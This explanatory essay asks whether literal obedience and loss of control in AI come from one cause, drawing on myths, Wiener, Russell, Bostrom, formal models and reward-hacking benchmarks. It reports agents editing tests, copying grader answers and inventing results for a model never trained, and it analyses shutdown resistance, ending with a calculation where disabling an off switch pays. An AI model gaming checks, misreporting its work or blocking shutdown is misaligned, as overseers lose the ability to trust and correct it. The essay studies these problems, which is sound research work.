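# Do Literal Obedience and Loss of Control in AI Share a Single Cause?

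## What are the two failures, and what would it mean for them to share a cause?

Discussions of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often focus on two failures. In literal obedience, a system follows the words of an instruction but defeats the intention behind them. In loss of control, a system acts so that people cannot confine, correct or stop it. Many writers treat the two as opposites, since doing exactly what an operator said seems the reverse of escaping the operator's control. Others make the single-cause claim, which holds that both failures come from a badly specified objective and that a system that escapes control is only a literally obedient system with more power.

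Much practical work depends on whether the two failures share a cause. If they do, developers who learn to state objectives properly protect people against both. If they don't, a company could build a system that understands every request perfectly and still be unable to switch it off.

Loss of control in its largest form is still hypothetical. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists it among malfunctions and describes it as a scenario in which at least one system operates beyond anyone's control and control is hard to regain. An agent disabling a single off switch is a far smaller event of the same kind, and researchers can stage it in experiments and count how often it happens.

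### The literal servant and the rebel

The literal servant is the much older figure. King Midas asks Dionysus to make everything he touches turn to gold, and his bread, wine and daughter turn to gold. Tithonus's lover asks for him to be immortal but forgets to ask for youth, so he lives on and keeps aging. In Goethe's 1797 ballad, the sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water but does not know the magic that stops it. When he splits it with an axe, both halves keep fetching. The golem of Prague, a clay figure made to guard the city's Jewish community, keeps guarding it beyond all reason until someone erases the word on its forehead. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) treats these as stories about language. Midas's wish went wrong because he could not list in advance every restriction it needed, not because anyone cheated him.

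The machine that rebels is mostly a modern figure. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", artificial workers rise up and wipe out humanity. In the *Terminator* films, a computer system called Skynet tries to exterminate humanity. An article on AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI risk, reports that many in the field dislike the Skynet comparison because audiences see the machine as malicious. Some defend the comparison because Skynet attacks when people try to disable it, and staying switched on would serve almost any goal. The article also warns that stories can illustrate a danger but are not evidence for it.

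Even the old stories don't fit neatly into one failure or the other. The apprentice has a flood and also a broom he cannot stop, but the broom doesn't resist him; he just lacks the spell. In 1674 Christoph Arnold recorded the story of a Polish golem that grew so tall that its maker, a rabbi, could no longer reach its forehead. The rabbi could regain control only because the golem obeyed him. He told it to take off its boots, and when it bent down he erased the letter, but the clay collapsed and crushed him.

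HAL 9000, the shipboard computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), belongs to both traditions. Two astronauts, Bowman and Poole, suspect HAL has made an error and, thinking it can't hear them, discuss disconnecting it. HAL reads their lips, kills Poole, locks Bowman out of the ship and cuts off life support to the hibernating crew members. An expert opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, *HAL-9000 (and AI) Shouldn't Keep You Up at Night*, calls this HAL's rebellion. A columnist for RealClearMarkets (2026) describes HAL as an optimizer that removed the crew because they threatened the mission. The columnist then combines the two readings, adding that optimizers stop taking orders once they grow powerful enough.

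Arthur C. Clarke's novel gives HAL a motive for murder that the film leaves open. HAL had a general duty to report information accurately and special orders to hide the purpose of the voyage from Bowman and Poole. If the crew were dead, HAL would have nobody to lie to. On this reading, the murders are a clear case of literal obedience because they satisfy both orders.

In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, an essay that first appeared in the 1990s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2020) considers how a lawyer might defend HAL. One plea is self-defence, because HAL faced disconnection, which in the novel means an "unimaginable state of unconsciousness". Dennett also considers the possibility that HAL believed its disconnection would endanger the mission. Clarke's text supports both explanations, and the killings look the same either way. To distinguish them, the astronauts would have to threaten to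 disconnect HAL while a second computer stood ready to complete the mission. A HAL that cared only about the mission would let them go ahead. Clarke never wrote such an episode, but experimenters can run this test on a real computer.

### Wiener's warning

The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised both fears in a 1960 article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He argued against the belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in, and that it therefore always stays open to human interference. His counterexample was a checkers program that used records of past games to revise how it weighted the game's factors. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener described such programs as escaping from their maker's completely effective control.

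Several of his examples concern a wrong purpose. If a military trains a machine on war games, and the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. A bottle factory set to maximum productivity can bankrupt its owner with bottles nobody will buy. He set these beside the sorcerer's apprentice and W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money after factory machinery kills his son. (He also listed the fisherman's genie from the *Arabian Nights* among literal-minded magic, which is odd, since that genie has vowed to kill the fisherman.)

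Other passages are about stopping a machine, which may work so fast that people do not know when to turn it off until it is too late, even if the off switch works. Wiener compared this with ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles are sound but the brain receives no signals about their position, so the patient cannot stand up.

Wiener's most famous sentence links the two concerns conditionally. If people use a machine they cannot efficiently interfere with once it has started, he wrote, they need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" matches what they actually want. People cannot interfere because the machine's action is fast and irrevocable, not because its purpose is wrong, but a wrong purpose then leads to disaster. Elsewhere in the article, Wiener uses slavery to describe another route to lost control, one that does not require a mistaken order. An owner wants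 a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but Wiener held that complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible. The clever Greek slave ended up dominating the less intelligent Roman master, and Wiener expected more capable machines to bring the same outcome closer.

### Two recent popular accounts

Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025), an essay by Eduardo Levy Yeyati, brought the same contrast to policy readers. HAL stands for obedience and Skynet for rebellion, and Yeyati argues that obedience is the greater danger. His real-world cases include the market crash that high-frequency trading programs triggered while optimizing for speed and profit, and YouTube's recommender, which promoted controversy because it kept people watching. He also cites military simulations suggesting that a drone may disable its communication link if the link blocks the mission. The drone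 is an odd example of obedience, because cutting the link puts it beyond its operators' reach, which is loss of control on any ordinary definition. Yeyati names no particular simulation, so readers cannot check how the behaviour came about.

Yeyati later all but withdraws the contrast. HAL kills to preserve its mission and Skynet kills to preserve itself, but Yeyati writes, "Either way, the core problem is misaligned optimization." This version of the single-cause claim is too loose to test. Any capable system that produces a bad result is, in some sense, optimizing something misaligned, so the phrase fits both failures whatever causes each one.

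*Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, by Schneier and Raghavan (July 2026), divides the failures differently. It proposes a measure of the gap between what a user asks an AI system to do and what the system does, judged by what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. (The name puns on the Gini coefficient, a measure of economic inequality.) Its "Dionysus" genie takes the request literally and produces a bad result. Asked for coffee, it buys a coffee plantation; asked to deal with spam calls, it changes the user's phone number. Its "golem" genie gets the right result but causes harm in the process. It books a flight by hacking the airline, or buys a concert ticket by posing as millions of buyers in the online queue. Schneier and Raghavan write that the two are not opposites and that one botched task can show both.

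The coefficient excludes plain mistakes, such as fetching figures for the wrong quarter, and attacks in which an outsider tricks the system. Schneier and Raghavan outline a benchmark but report no results. They want testers to score the two genies separately and together, weight each failure by the harm it would do, and run the same model with more and less freedom to act. They also foresee that a model could easily cheat its way to a perfect score by stalling or refusing to do anything.

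Their golem genie resembles the rebel more than their Dionysus genie does, but it still differs from the rebel. An agent that hacks an airline has harmed other people, but it may still stop as soon as its user tells it to. However, they extend the idea to escape in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, where they write that the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and broke into the company Hugging Face that July had taken its goal literally.

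Whether such an event is genie behaviour or rogue behaviour depends partly on what the system had been told. On August 4, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that models had accessed the code-sharing site GitHub without authorization during one of its hacking exercises. The prompts set three connected environments as targets but didn't list anything the models must not do on the internet. In Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities*, Schneier said the models went well beyond the assignment without breaking any explicit prohibition. Other observers objected to the word "rogue" because the models had been told to hack. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an assignment includes expectations that its wording doesn't state.

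### Instruction, intention, reward and learned goal

"What the machine was told" can refer to four different things, and an example from Raghavan and Schneier shows how they differ. Tests are small programs that run the main program and check that it works. Someone tells a coding agent to make the tests pass, and the agent edits the tests so that they no longer report failures.

The instruction is the words the person gives the system, here "make the tests pass." The intention is what the person wanted those words to bring about, including limits left unsaid. Here the person wanted a working program, with the tests left alone, because the tests are only evidence that the program works. The agent carried out the instruction in a way that defeated the intention. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) also distinguishes doing what a person instructs from doing what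 that person intends, and adds that an intention may itself be faulty even when the person expresses it clearly.

Sloppy wording can blur that distinction. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, includes the log of an agent repairing Django, a widely used web framework. The instructions said that you "DON'T have to modify" the tests. The agent noted this and decided to create a separate test file. The paper classifies this as a modification made despite a constraint. A literal reader could reply that the agent changed no existing test, and that "don't have to" doesn't mean "must not".

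A model's reward and learned goal both come from training. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, and a scorer (a program, another model or a person) gives each attempt a number, the reward. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. Training therefore searches for weights that raise the average value of R(x, y), where x is a task, y is what the model did, and R is the score. What people intended enters that expression only to the extent that R reflects it. For conversation, R can come from human ratings, and Yeyati warns that a system may learn to win approval at the expense of being truthful. For code, R can be as simple as whether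 the tests pass.

Developers turn the trained model into an agent by wrapping it in a harness, which is software that gives the model an instruction, carries out the actions it chooses (opening a file, running a test, visiting a website), returns the results, and repeats until the job is finished. In ordinary use, the agent receives no reward and acts on whatever training left in its weights. Its learned goal is what it actually steers towards, and researchers mostly have to infer that goal from how the agent behaves when two possible goals would lead to different actions.

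*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) lists instructions, expressed intentions, revealed or informed preferences, well-being and values among the things a designer might want a reward to encode. A reward that accurately encodes the instruction could therefore be the wrong one for a designer who cared about the intention.

The agent's edit to the test file could have several causes, and the log would show the same edit in each case. The scorer may have counted passing tests without checking whether the agent had altered them, so editing the tests raised the reward. This would be reward misspecification, in which the reward ranks outcomes differently than the designers would. Or the scorer may have been sound, and the agent learned a goal such as "finish with no failures showing", which matched the reward on every training task but not on this job. Researchers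 call that goal misgeneralization. Or the agent may have learned to follow wording closely, and the user worded the request poorly.

Researchers readily find behaviour of this sort. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment that made it easy to cheat, either by writing the expected answers into the program or by editing the test files. They saw explicit cheating by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and misaligned behaviour by those two and Google's Gemini CLI.

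*SpecBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring the distance between instruction and intention. Its 30 programming jobs range from a parser for a common data format to an operating-system kernel. Each has a written specification, visible tests that exercise one feature at a time, and hidden tests that combine the features as a real user would. Every leading agent scored about as high as possible on the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden results grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the code. *SpecBench* treats that gap as a measure of cheating, which seems premature because a long program can also contain accidental bugs that appear only when its parts work together. Gabor and colleagues found that hidden tests did little to help them catch cheating, and that a language model acting as judge did very well in clear cases. Neither benchmark can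 establish which of the histories above produced the behaviour.

In a different version of the example, the operator sends a shutdown command when the agent is halfway through the job. The agent blocks the command, keeps running, and repairs the program honestly until every test passes. It has carried out the original instruction but defeated the intention, since the person's unstated limits surely included stopping on request. The possible training histories are also similar. The scorer may have rewarded finished work but never rewarded stopping, or the training tasks may have contained no shutdowns. This resemblance is the main reason the single-cause claim is attractive.

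The two cases still differ. In the shutdown case, the work is good and the tests pass for the right reason, but the operator has lost the means of correcting the agent. A programmer who notices edited tests can restore the files and run the agent again, whereas an operator who notices a blocked shutdown can't rely on the usual remedy. If the operator had explicitly told the agent to allow a shutdown, then blocking it broke an instruction, and "literal obedience" doesn't describe what the agent did.

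### What a shared cause would require

Two failures share a cause if changing one factor, with everything else held fixed, changes both. This is a stronger claim than saying that both agents departed from someone's intention, which only gives the failures a common description. Suppose developers discover that their scorer has been rewarding edited tests, so they close the loophole and retrain the agent on the same tasks. Test-editing should fall. If the loophole also caused the blocked shutdowns, those should fall too, even though the developers changed nothing related to shutdown. If blocked shutdowns continue at the old rate, the two failures had different causes in that agent, even if they look alike.

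Some conditions are necessary for both failures but don't explain why either happened. Both agents needed permission to change files, and withdrawing it would have prevented both failures, just as removing oxygen would put out both a candle and a forest fire, even if different matches lit them. So experimenters also need to add the suspected cause to a system that behaves well. A sufficient cause should produce both failures, while a condition that both merely require may produce only one, or neither, until something else is present. Experimenters must also measure the two failures independently. If they count every blocked shutdown as a case of literal obedience, each one adds to both counts, so the counts will rise together even if the failures have different causes.

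Four answers are worth testing in this way.

| Candidate answer | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The failures are opposites | More obedience means less escape | Training for stricter obedience makes an agent harder to stop |
| (b) Both come from a misspecified objective | Correcting the instruction or the reward reduces both | A system escapes although its instruction and reward were right |
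| (c) Both come from competent pursuit of an unintended goal, wherever the mismatch arose | Both failures follow the learned goal; a better reward helps only if it changes that goal | Correcting the learned goal cures one failure and leaves the other as it was |
| (d) They share one condition, but escape needs further ones | Removing the shared condition reduces both; adding it produces escape only in some settings | Escape appears wherever literal obedience does, with nothing else needed |

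Answer (b) is the usual form of the single-cause claim. Its standard example is an imaginary machine that turns the world into paper clips because someone told it to make them. Answers (b) and (c) agree about an agent whose scorer rewarded edited tests, but they disagree about an agent that learned to pursue something else even though its reward was right throughout. Supporters of (d) need to name the further conditions, or their answer will fit any result. Plausible conditions include access to the off switch, a situation in which being stopped would prevent the system from achieving its goal, and a lack of corrigibility. A corrigible system is ready to let people correct it or shut it down even when that would prevent it from achieving its goal.

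For (a), much depends on which instruction the system obeys. The Polish rabbi could reach the letter because his golem followed the newest order. A coding agent trained to complete its original task exactly as written might block a newer order to stop, and judged by the original instruction alone, it would be more obedient for doing so.

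## How does a badly specified objective produce literal but unwanted results?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known case for the single-cause claim in the book *Human Compatible* (2019). The argument starts from what *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) calls the "standard model" of building AI, in which people define an objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. A planning program, for example, gets a cost function and looks for the sequence of actions that reaches a goal and minimizes that function. In reinforcement learning, the objective is the reward.

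The next premise is that people can't state what they want completely and correctly. They can in Go, where the rules define winning, but a machine working in the world affects many things its designers never thought to mention. An article from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, imagines someone asking a household robot for a high-protein dinner when there is no meat in the house. The robot cooks the owner's cat. Russell, whom the article quotes, calls this sort of error the King Midas problem, in which a machine brilliantly pursues the wrong objective.

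A machine of this kind gives no weight to anything its objective omits, even if it understands what it is doing. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had said that a program could not be clever enough to subvert society in pursuit of goals people gave it, yet not understand the trouble it was causing them. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, replies that the program may well understand. The trouble is damage to things people value that the goals left out, so the machine's objective gives it no reason to avoid that damage.

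Greater capability makes the results worse, because a more capable machine finds more ways to raise its score and acts on a larger scale. Russell warns that people may also lose control altogether, as machines take preemptive steps to make sure they aren't switched off before achieving their stated objectives. Those objectives would be "ones that we ourselves have inserted", so losing control doesn't require a machine to develop a will of its own.

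How well this argument fits current AI depends on what "objective" means. A route planner's objective is part of its program, but a language model's learned goal may match neither its reward nor its instruction. The argument applies to a language model only if the model single-mindedly pursues one of them.

### Perverse instantiation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described the literal failure five years earlier in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called it perverse instantiation. Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won’t Kill Us* explains the term as a system meeting its final goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. For example, a system told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into a permanent grin.

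An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) follows Bostrom in describing how programmers might try to patch that goal. When they forbid direct interference with facial muscles, the system stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. When they ask for happiness instead, it puts electrodes in people's pleasure centres. Programmers overlook such methods because their habits of thought rule them out before they come to mind. A machine searching for the most efficient method may not rule them out.

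*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, follows one of these examples through to loss of control. The system's goal throughout is to "make the project's sponsor happy", and only its abilities change. While it is weak, it gives helpful answers and makes money, and the sponsor grows happier as the system improves. Once it is clever enough to think of the electrodes, it uses them if it can already overpower everyone. If it can't, it may hide the idea until nobody can resist.

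Bostrom uses a series of examples to argue that patches fail, but a critic can answer each example with another patch. After several rounds of this, the IEET essay concedes that it is unclear what to make of so many imagined possibilities. A mathematical argument is easier to assess because readers can check each assumption.

### Why omissions go to extremes

Suppose a firm can divide 10 units of effort between the speed *s* and the safety *t* of its delivery robots, and the true value of the result is V = √s + √t. The square roots mean that each extra unit of speed or safety adds less value than the one before. The best split is 5 and 5, which gives a value of 4.47. Suppose the firm then lets a system choose the split, but the system's objective counts only speed. Every unit moved from safety to speed raises the system's score, so it puts all 10 units into speed, and V falls to 3.16.

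| Speed | Safety | True value V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

If the robots start out slow and very safe, the objective looks good for quite a while, because speed and true value rise together up to the even split. Moving one unit past that point lowers true value by only 0.02, but moving the last unit lowers it by 0.84. A firm that watched the early results would have little warning of the larger losses.

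Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version. In their model, the world has L attributes, and the person wants more of each. The attributes share a resource constraint, so once the available resources run out, raising one attribute means lowering another. The robot's objective includes only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L, and increases with each of them. The robot raises its score until it reaches the highest feasible value, or without limit if there is no highest value.

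They show that if the robot settles at a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little without lowering its score and use the freed resources to improve an attribute that does count. Its score would then rise, so the state wouldn't be final.

An attribute at its minimum isn't necessarily a disaster. If V were s + t, ten units of speed would be worth as much as an even split, and the omission would do no harm. But if V were log s + log t, it would fall without limit as safety approached zero. A further theorem shows that the exact condition for unlimited harm is that, for every level of value *u*, the set of feasible states worth at least *u* is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable,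 which is typical where returns diminish. Then, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimization takes true value below *u*, whichever attributes the designer included.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the designers put those two in the objective. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls. Optimizing any other pair of attributes also ends in a loss.

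The harm depends on the robot going to the limit. A system that stopped at six units of speed would do the delivery firm almost no harm, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists this result among work on limiting optimization power to make bad objectives less dangerous. Bostrom doubted that a modest target would hold a system back. As the IEET essay recounts, a machine told to make a million paper clips can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it keeps going to reduce the tiny chance that it has failed. An obvious repair is to let it stop at 95 percent confidence. Bostrom objects that it might reach 95 percent by some method no person would choose. That is a fair worry, but it doesn't show that the machine would keep going forever.

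### When the objective omits people's control

Adding a third attribute, people's ability to intervene (*c*), turns the delivery example into a model of escape. True value is now √s + √t + √c, with the same 10 units to divide among all three. An even split is best, giving a value of 5.48. A system that counts only speed again puts all 10 units into speed, leaving safety and control at zero. The firm can see that its robots have become dangerous but can no longer intervene.

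Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell come close to stating the strongest form of the claim that literal obedience and loss of control share a single cause. One of their remedies for incomplete objectives is regular supervision, in which a person sees what the robot has done at fixed intervals and then keeps the objective, replaces it, or sends an OFF signal. If the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can react, a person who keeps updating the objective can secure steady improvement. In their mathematical model, OFF always works because it sets the robot's rate of change to zero by definition. They note that the remedy requires a robot that does not hinder people's ability to adjust its objective. But if that ability is one of the attributes the objective leaves out, their theorem about unmentioned attributes applies to it too, and optimization uses it up along with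 the others.

On this account, a system can escape human control without being hostile to supervision or having any goal beyond the one it was given. Control is lost for the same reason safety is. The account makes three large assumptions, however. The first is that control competes with the objective for resources. This is true of every attribute in the model by construction, but in practice it varies. A rule that a person must approve each delivery slows the robots down every day, while an off switch doesn't hinder them until somebody is about to press it. The second is that the system can reach any feasible state. A program that can't touch its own switch, or the people near it, can't drive *c* to zero however strongly its objective favours doing so. The third is that the system pursues the objective people gave it.

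Even so, the objective in this model omits two things, safety and control, and a designer can correct each omission separately. An objective that counts speed and control leads to 5 units of each and no safety, which is a bad result, but people can still step in and change it. An objective that counts speed and safety leads to 5 units of each and no control, so the deliveries are fast and safe, but nobody can stop them. Correcting one omission therefore fixes one failure and leaves the other. The two failures have the same kind of cause, but each comes from a different mistake.

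A single change that reduces both literal failures and loss of control would have to work at a deeper level, and Russell proposes one. In an "assistance game", a robot tries to maximize a person's reward function without knowing it, so it has to learn from what the person does and says. Such a robot generally avoids disturbing features of the world whose value it doesn't know, which protects against literal failures. It also has a nonnegative incentive to let people switch it off, since their wish to do so is evidence about what they want. On this account, the shared factor is that the machine treats its stated objective as complete and final.

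### The early catalogue of loopholes

Researchers were collecting real cases of literal optimization well before language models worked as agents. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) drew on a list of about 60. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks. In another, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a bug in the simulator.

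A badly specified objective can also reward a means as if it were an end. In the most famous case, the boat-racing game Coast Runners, designers gave an agent extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course to encourage it toward the finish. The boat went in circles hitting the same blocks. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a small error of this kind can produce similar behavior. In its main example, an agent can stay at a stepping stone, whose true reward is −1, or go on to a goal worth a large amount M and then spend a very long time in an ordinary state worth nothing. If the proxy reward gives the stepping stone even a small fraction of M, the agent earns the highest average score by staying there forever.

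No one gave these agents instructions in words. The reward was their only statement of the task, and they satisfied it literally. Krakovna and colleagues therefore blame the task specification, not the learning algorithm. They also say that designers can safely assume an agent can't affect its own specification when it runs in a closed simulator, but not when it runs outside one. In the real world a reward function is a file on a computer, and an advanced system might take over that computer and set its reward to a high value. The designers would then lose a means of correcting the system, which is a step towards loss of control.

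### How often current agents game their scorers

Current agents receive a task in words and can often inspect the software that will grade them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models practical jobs in a closed computing environment, such as cleaning data, tracing faults through server logs, speeding up code and reconstructing damaged files. Each job could be solved honestly but also offered shortcuts like those in common testing setups, such as grading scripts and stray metadata that the agent could read. The prompt asked the agent to complete the task and didn't mention cheating or monitoring. Thaman scored correctness separately from exploits, which a program identified from a full log of the agent's actions.

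On standard tasks the rate ranged from zero for two Claude models to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning without the usual fine-tuning on examples first. Thaman then made the tasks harder to complete honestly, with more data and tighter limits on time and memory, but left the shortcuts unchanged.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder versions |
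|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models cheated more on the harder versions. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to mean much alone, but the overall pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance. Agents seem to take shortcuts when honest work becomes harder by comparison. The newest of these models is about a year old, so the rates are a poor guide to how often agents in late 2026 cheat.

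Thaman also hardened the environment by protecting the grading files, tightening the checks and restricting what agents could read. Exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while task success barely changed (83.2 against 82.8 percent). This supports the view that a better specification reduces gaming, but it doesn't show whether the agents' goals had changed, because hardening mostly removes opportunities to cheat.

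Other tests have produced far higher rates. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, published a Frontier Risk Report in May 2026 covering February and March. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that METR found Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of its attempts at tasks from an early version of a test called MirrorCode, using elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. Opus 4.6's immediate predecessor never cheated on Thaman's standard tasks. The tests differ in difficulty and in what they count, so no single percentage should be treated as a property of a model.

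In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an agent completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*.

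Such counts depend on someone recognizing a cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) avoids this problem by planting a known vulnerability in each of 89 coding environments, so that software can automatically detect when an agent uses it. Cheating also occurs outside tests. Rogero cites the research group Transluce's analysis of real coding sessions, which looked for agents that lied about succeeding or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2 percent of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case.

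The evidence for Russell's premise that capability makes matters worse is mixed. Rogero finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but not that they always cheat more often. The coding company Cursor found that more capable models generally do cheat more often, except for OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench*, which sets tasks that no honest program can pass, found the same pattern, except in Claude models. *SpecBench* found that more capable models cheated less overall.

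### When gaming the scorer breaks the instruction

Thaman describes two episodes that show why many of these cases are not literal obedience to a person. In one, o3's task was to search a large log for entries that met certain conditions and write their identifiers to a file. Doing this honestly takes about eight steps, but the model found a folder of grading data that already contained the identifiers and copied them to the file in two steps. The file was correct, and the task description hadn't mentioned the folder, so it is fair to say that o3 followed the instructions literally.

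In the other, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was told to prepare data, train a small statistical model and report how well it performed. The agent read the checking script and saw that it tested only whether a report contained three numbers and whether a model file existed. The agent then invented plausible numbers and saved an empty file. In its written reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". The submission passed the script's checks, but even a literal reading of the instruction doesn't permit reporting results for a model that was never trained.

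Adding an explicit prohibition doesn't reliably reduce reward hacking. Rogero reproduces a 2025 METR experiment that varied the wording of a prompt. The rate of reward hacking was 80 percent with the original wording, 80 percent with "Please do not cheat", 70 percent with "Please do not reward hack", and 95 percent with an instruction to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. Every figure is a multiple of five, which suggests few runs, so the differences between wordings may be noise, but noise is less likely to explain the high rate under all of them. Citing METR's Frontier Risk Report and *ImpossibleBench*, Rogero adds that agents sometimes mention such a prohibition in their written reasoning and then ignore it.

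OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, fine-tuned o3 to hold particular beliefs about what its users and developers wanted and what the grading algorithm would reward, then tested which it followed when the two disagreed. Rogero reports that o3 strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training progressed. A system like that is literally obedient only to the reward, so rewording the instruction would do little to fix the problem. Developers would have to correct the grader, or whatever the model had learned from the old one.

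## Why would a system with almost any goal resist being stopped?

The best-known argument that advanced systems will resist shutdown rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that many different final goals favour the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. If the claim is right, a system has the same reason to stay on whether its goal is sensible or foolish. An agent that copies answers from a grading folder may still stop when someone presses the off switch, so that kind of cheating is weak evidence about loss of control.

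### From a chess robot to a coffee robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented the argument at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, using the example of a chess-playing robot. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he warns that unless people design the robot very carefully, it will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. The argument applies to any system that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, however engineers build it. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so letting someone switch it off would be very bad for its goal. It also has a reason to acquire more space, time, energy and matter, because these would help with almost any goal.

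The paper behind the talk, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), uses "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so a chess robot could still be designed to let people switch it off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), Omohundro recalls that he expected audiences to ask how to design safe systems of this sort, but some listeners instead stood up, red in the face, and shouted.

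Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave this claim its standard form and named it the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some things would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. A machine need not value any of these for its own sake, just as people file tax returns to avoid trouble for their other plans and not because they have a drive to file them. For this reason, Bostrom disliked the word "drive".

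Bostrom considered keeping the same goals more fundamental than survival for software. A program can copy itself, and losing the original may hardly matter if a copy with the same goal keeps running. Such a system could let people shut it down but resist retraining that would change its goal. People would still have lost control of it, because they couldn't correct it.

Russell gives the shortest version of the argument in *Human Compatible*. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) repeats it as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Fetching coffee is a harmless goal, but a robot with no other goal still has a reason to avoid being switched off until it has delivered the coffee.

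However, a modest goal may give a system no reason to gather power. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stockpiling resources or improving its own intelligence would delay the delivery. Resistance to shutdown and the pursuit of resources are separate predictions, though writers usually present them together.

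### What the argument assumes

The argument applies to a system with a goal only if four premises are true of it. If any one is false, the system has either no sufficient reason to resist being stopped or no means of doing so.

| Premise | A system that lacks it |
|---|---|
| Its goal concerns future outcomes | A program that scores each action by its immediate result and ignores what follows |
| It takes into account that people could switch it off | A chess engine whose model of the world contains only the board |
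| It can affect whether they do | An agent that can't reach its switch or influence the people near it |
| It has no stronger reason to allow shutdown | An agent that gives more weight to a stop command than to its task |

Chess engines beat every human player, but they never resist when someone closes the program, because nothing on the board represents that event. Great skill at a task is therefore not enough to make a system resist being stopped. An agent that can edit files and has read a notice about a coming shutdown has the information it needs to resist and perhaps the means, so its response depends a lot on whether training gave it a strong enough reason to stop.

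The argument also assumes that the system has goals and pursues them fairly consistently. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that many versions of the argument treat agents as optimizers of this kind, and that real systems may not be like this.

### When disabling the switch pays

Suppose an agent scores 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise, and there is a 30 percent chance that someone will stop it first. Disabling its off switch would guarantee that it finishes, but the effort and delay would subtract 0.05 from its score. The agent's expected score is 0.7 if it leaves the switch alone and 0.95 if it disables it, so it scores higher on average by disabling the switch.

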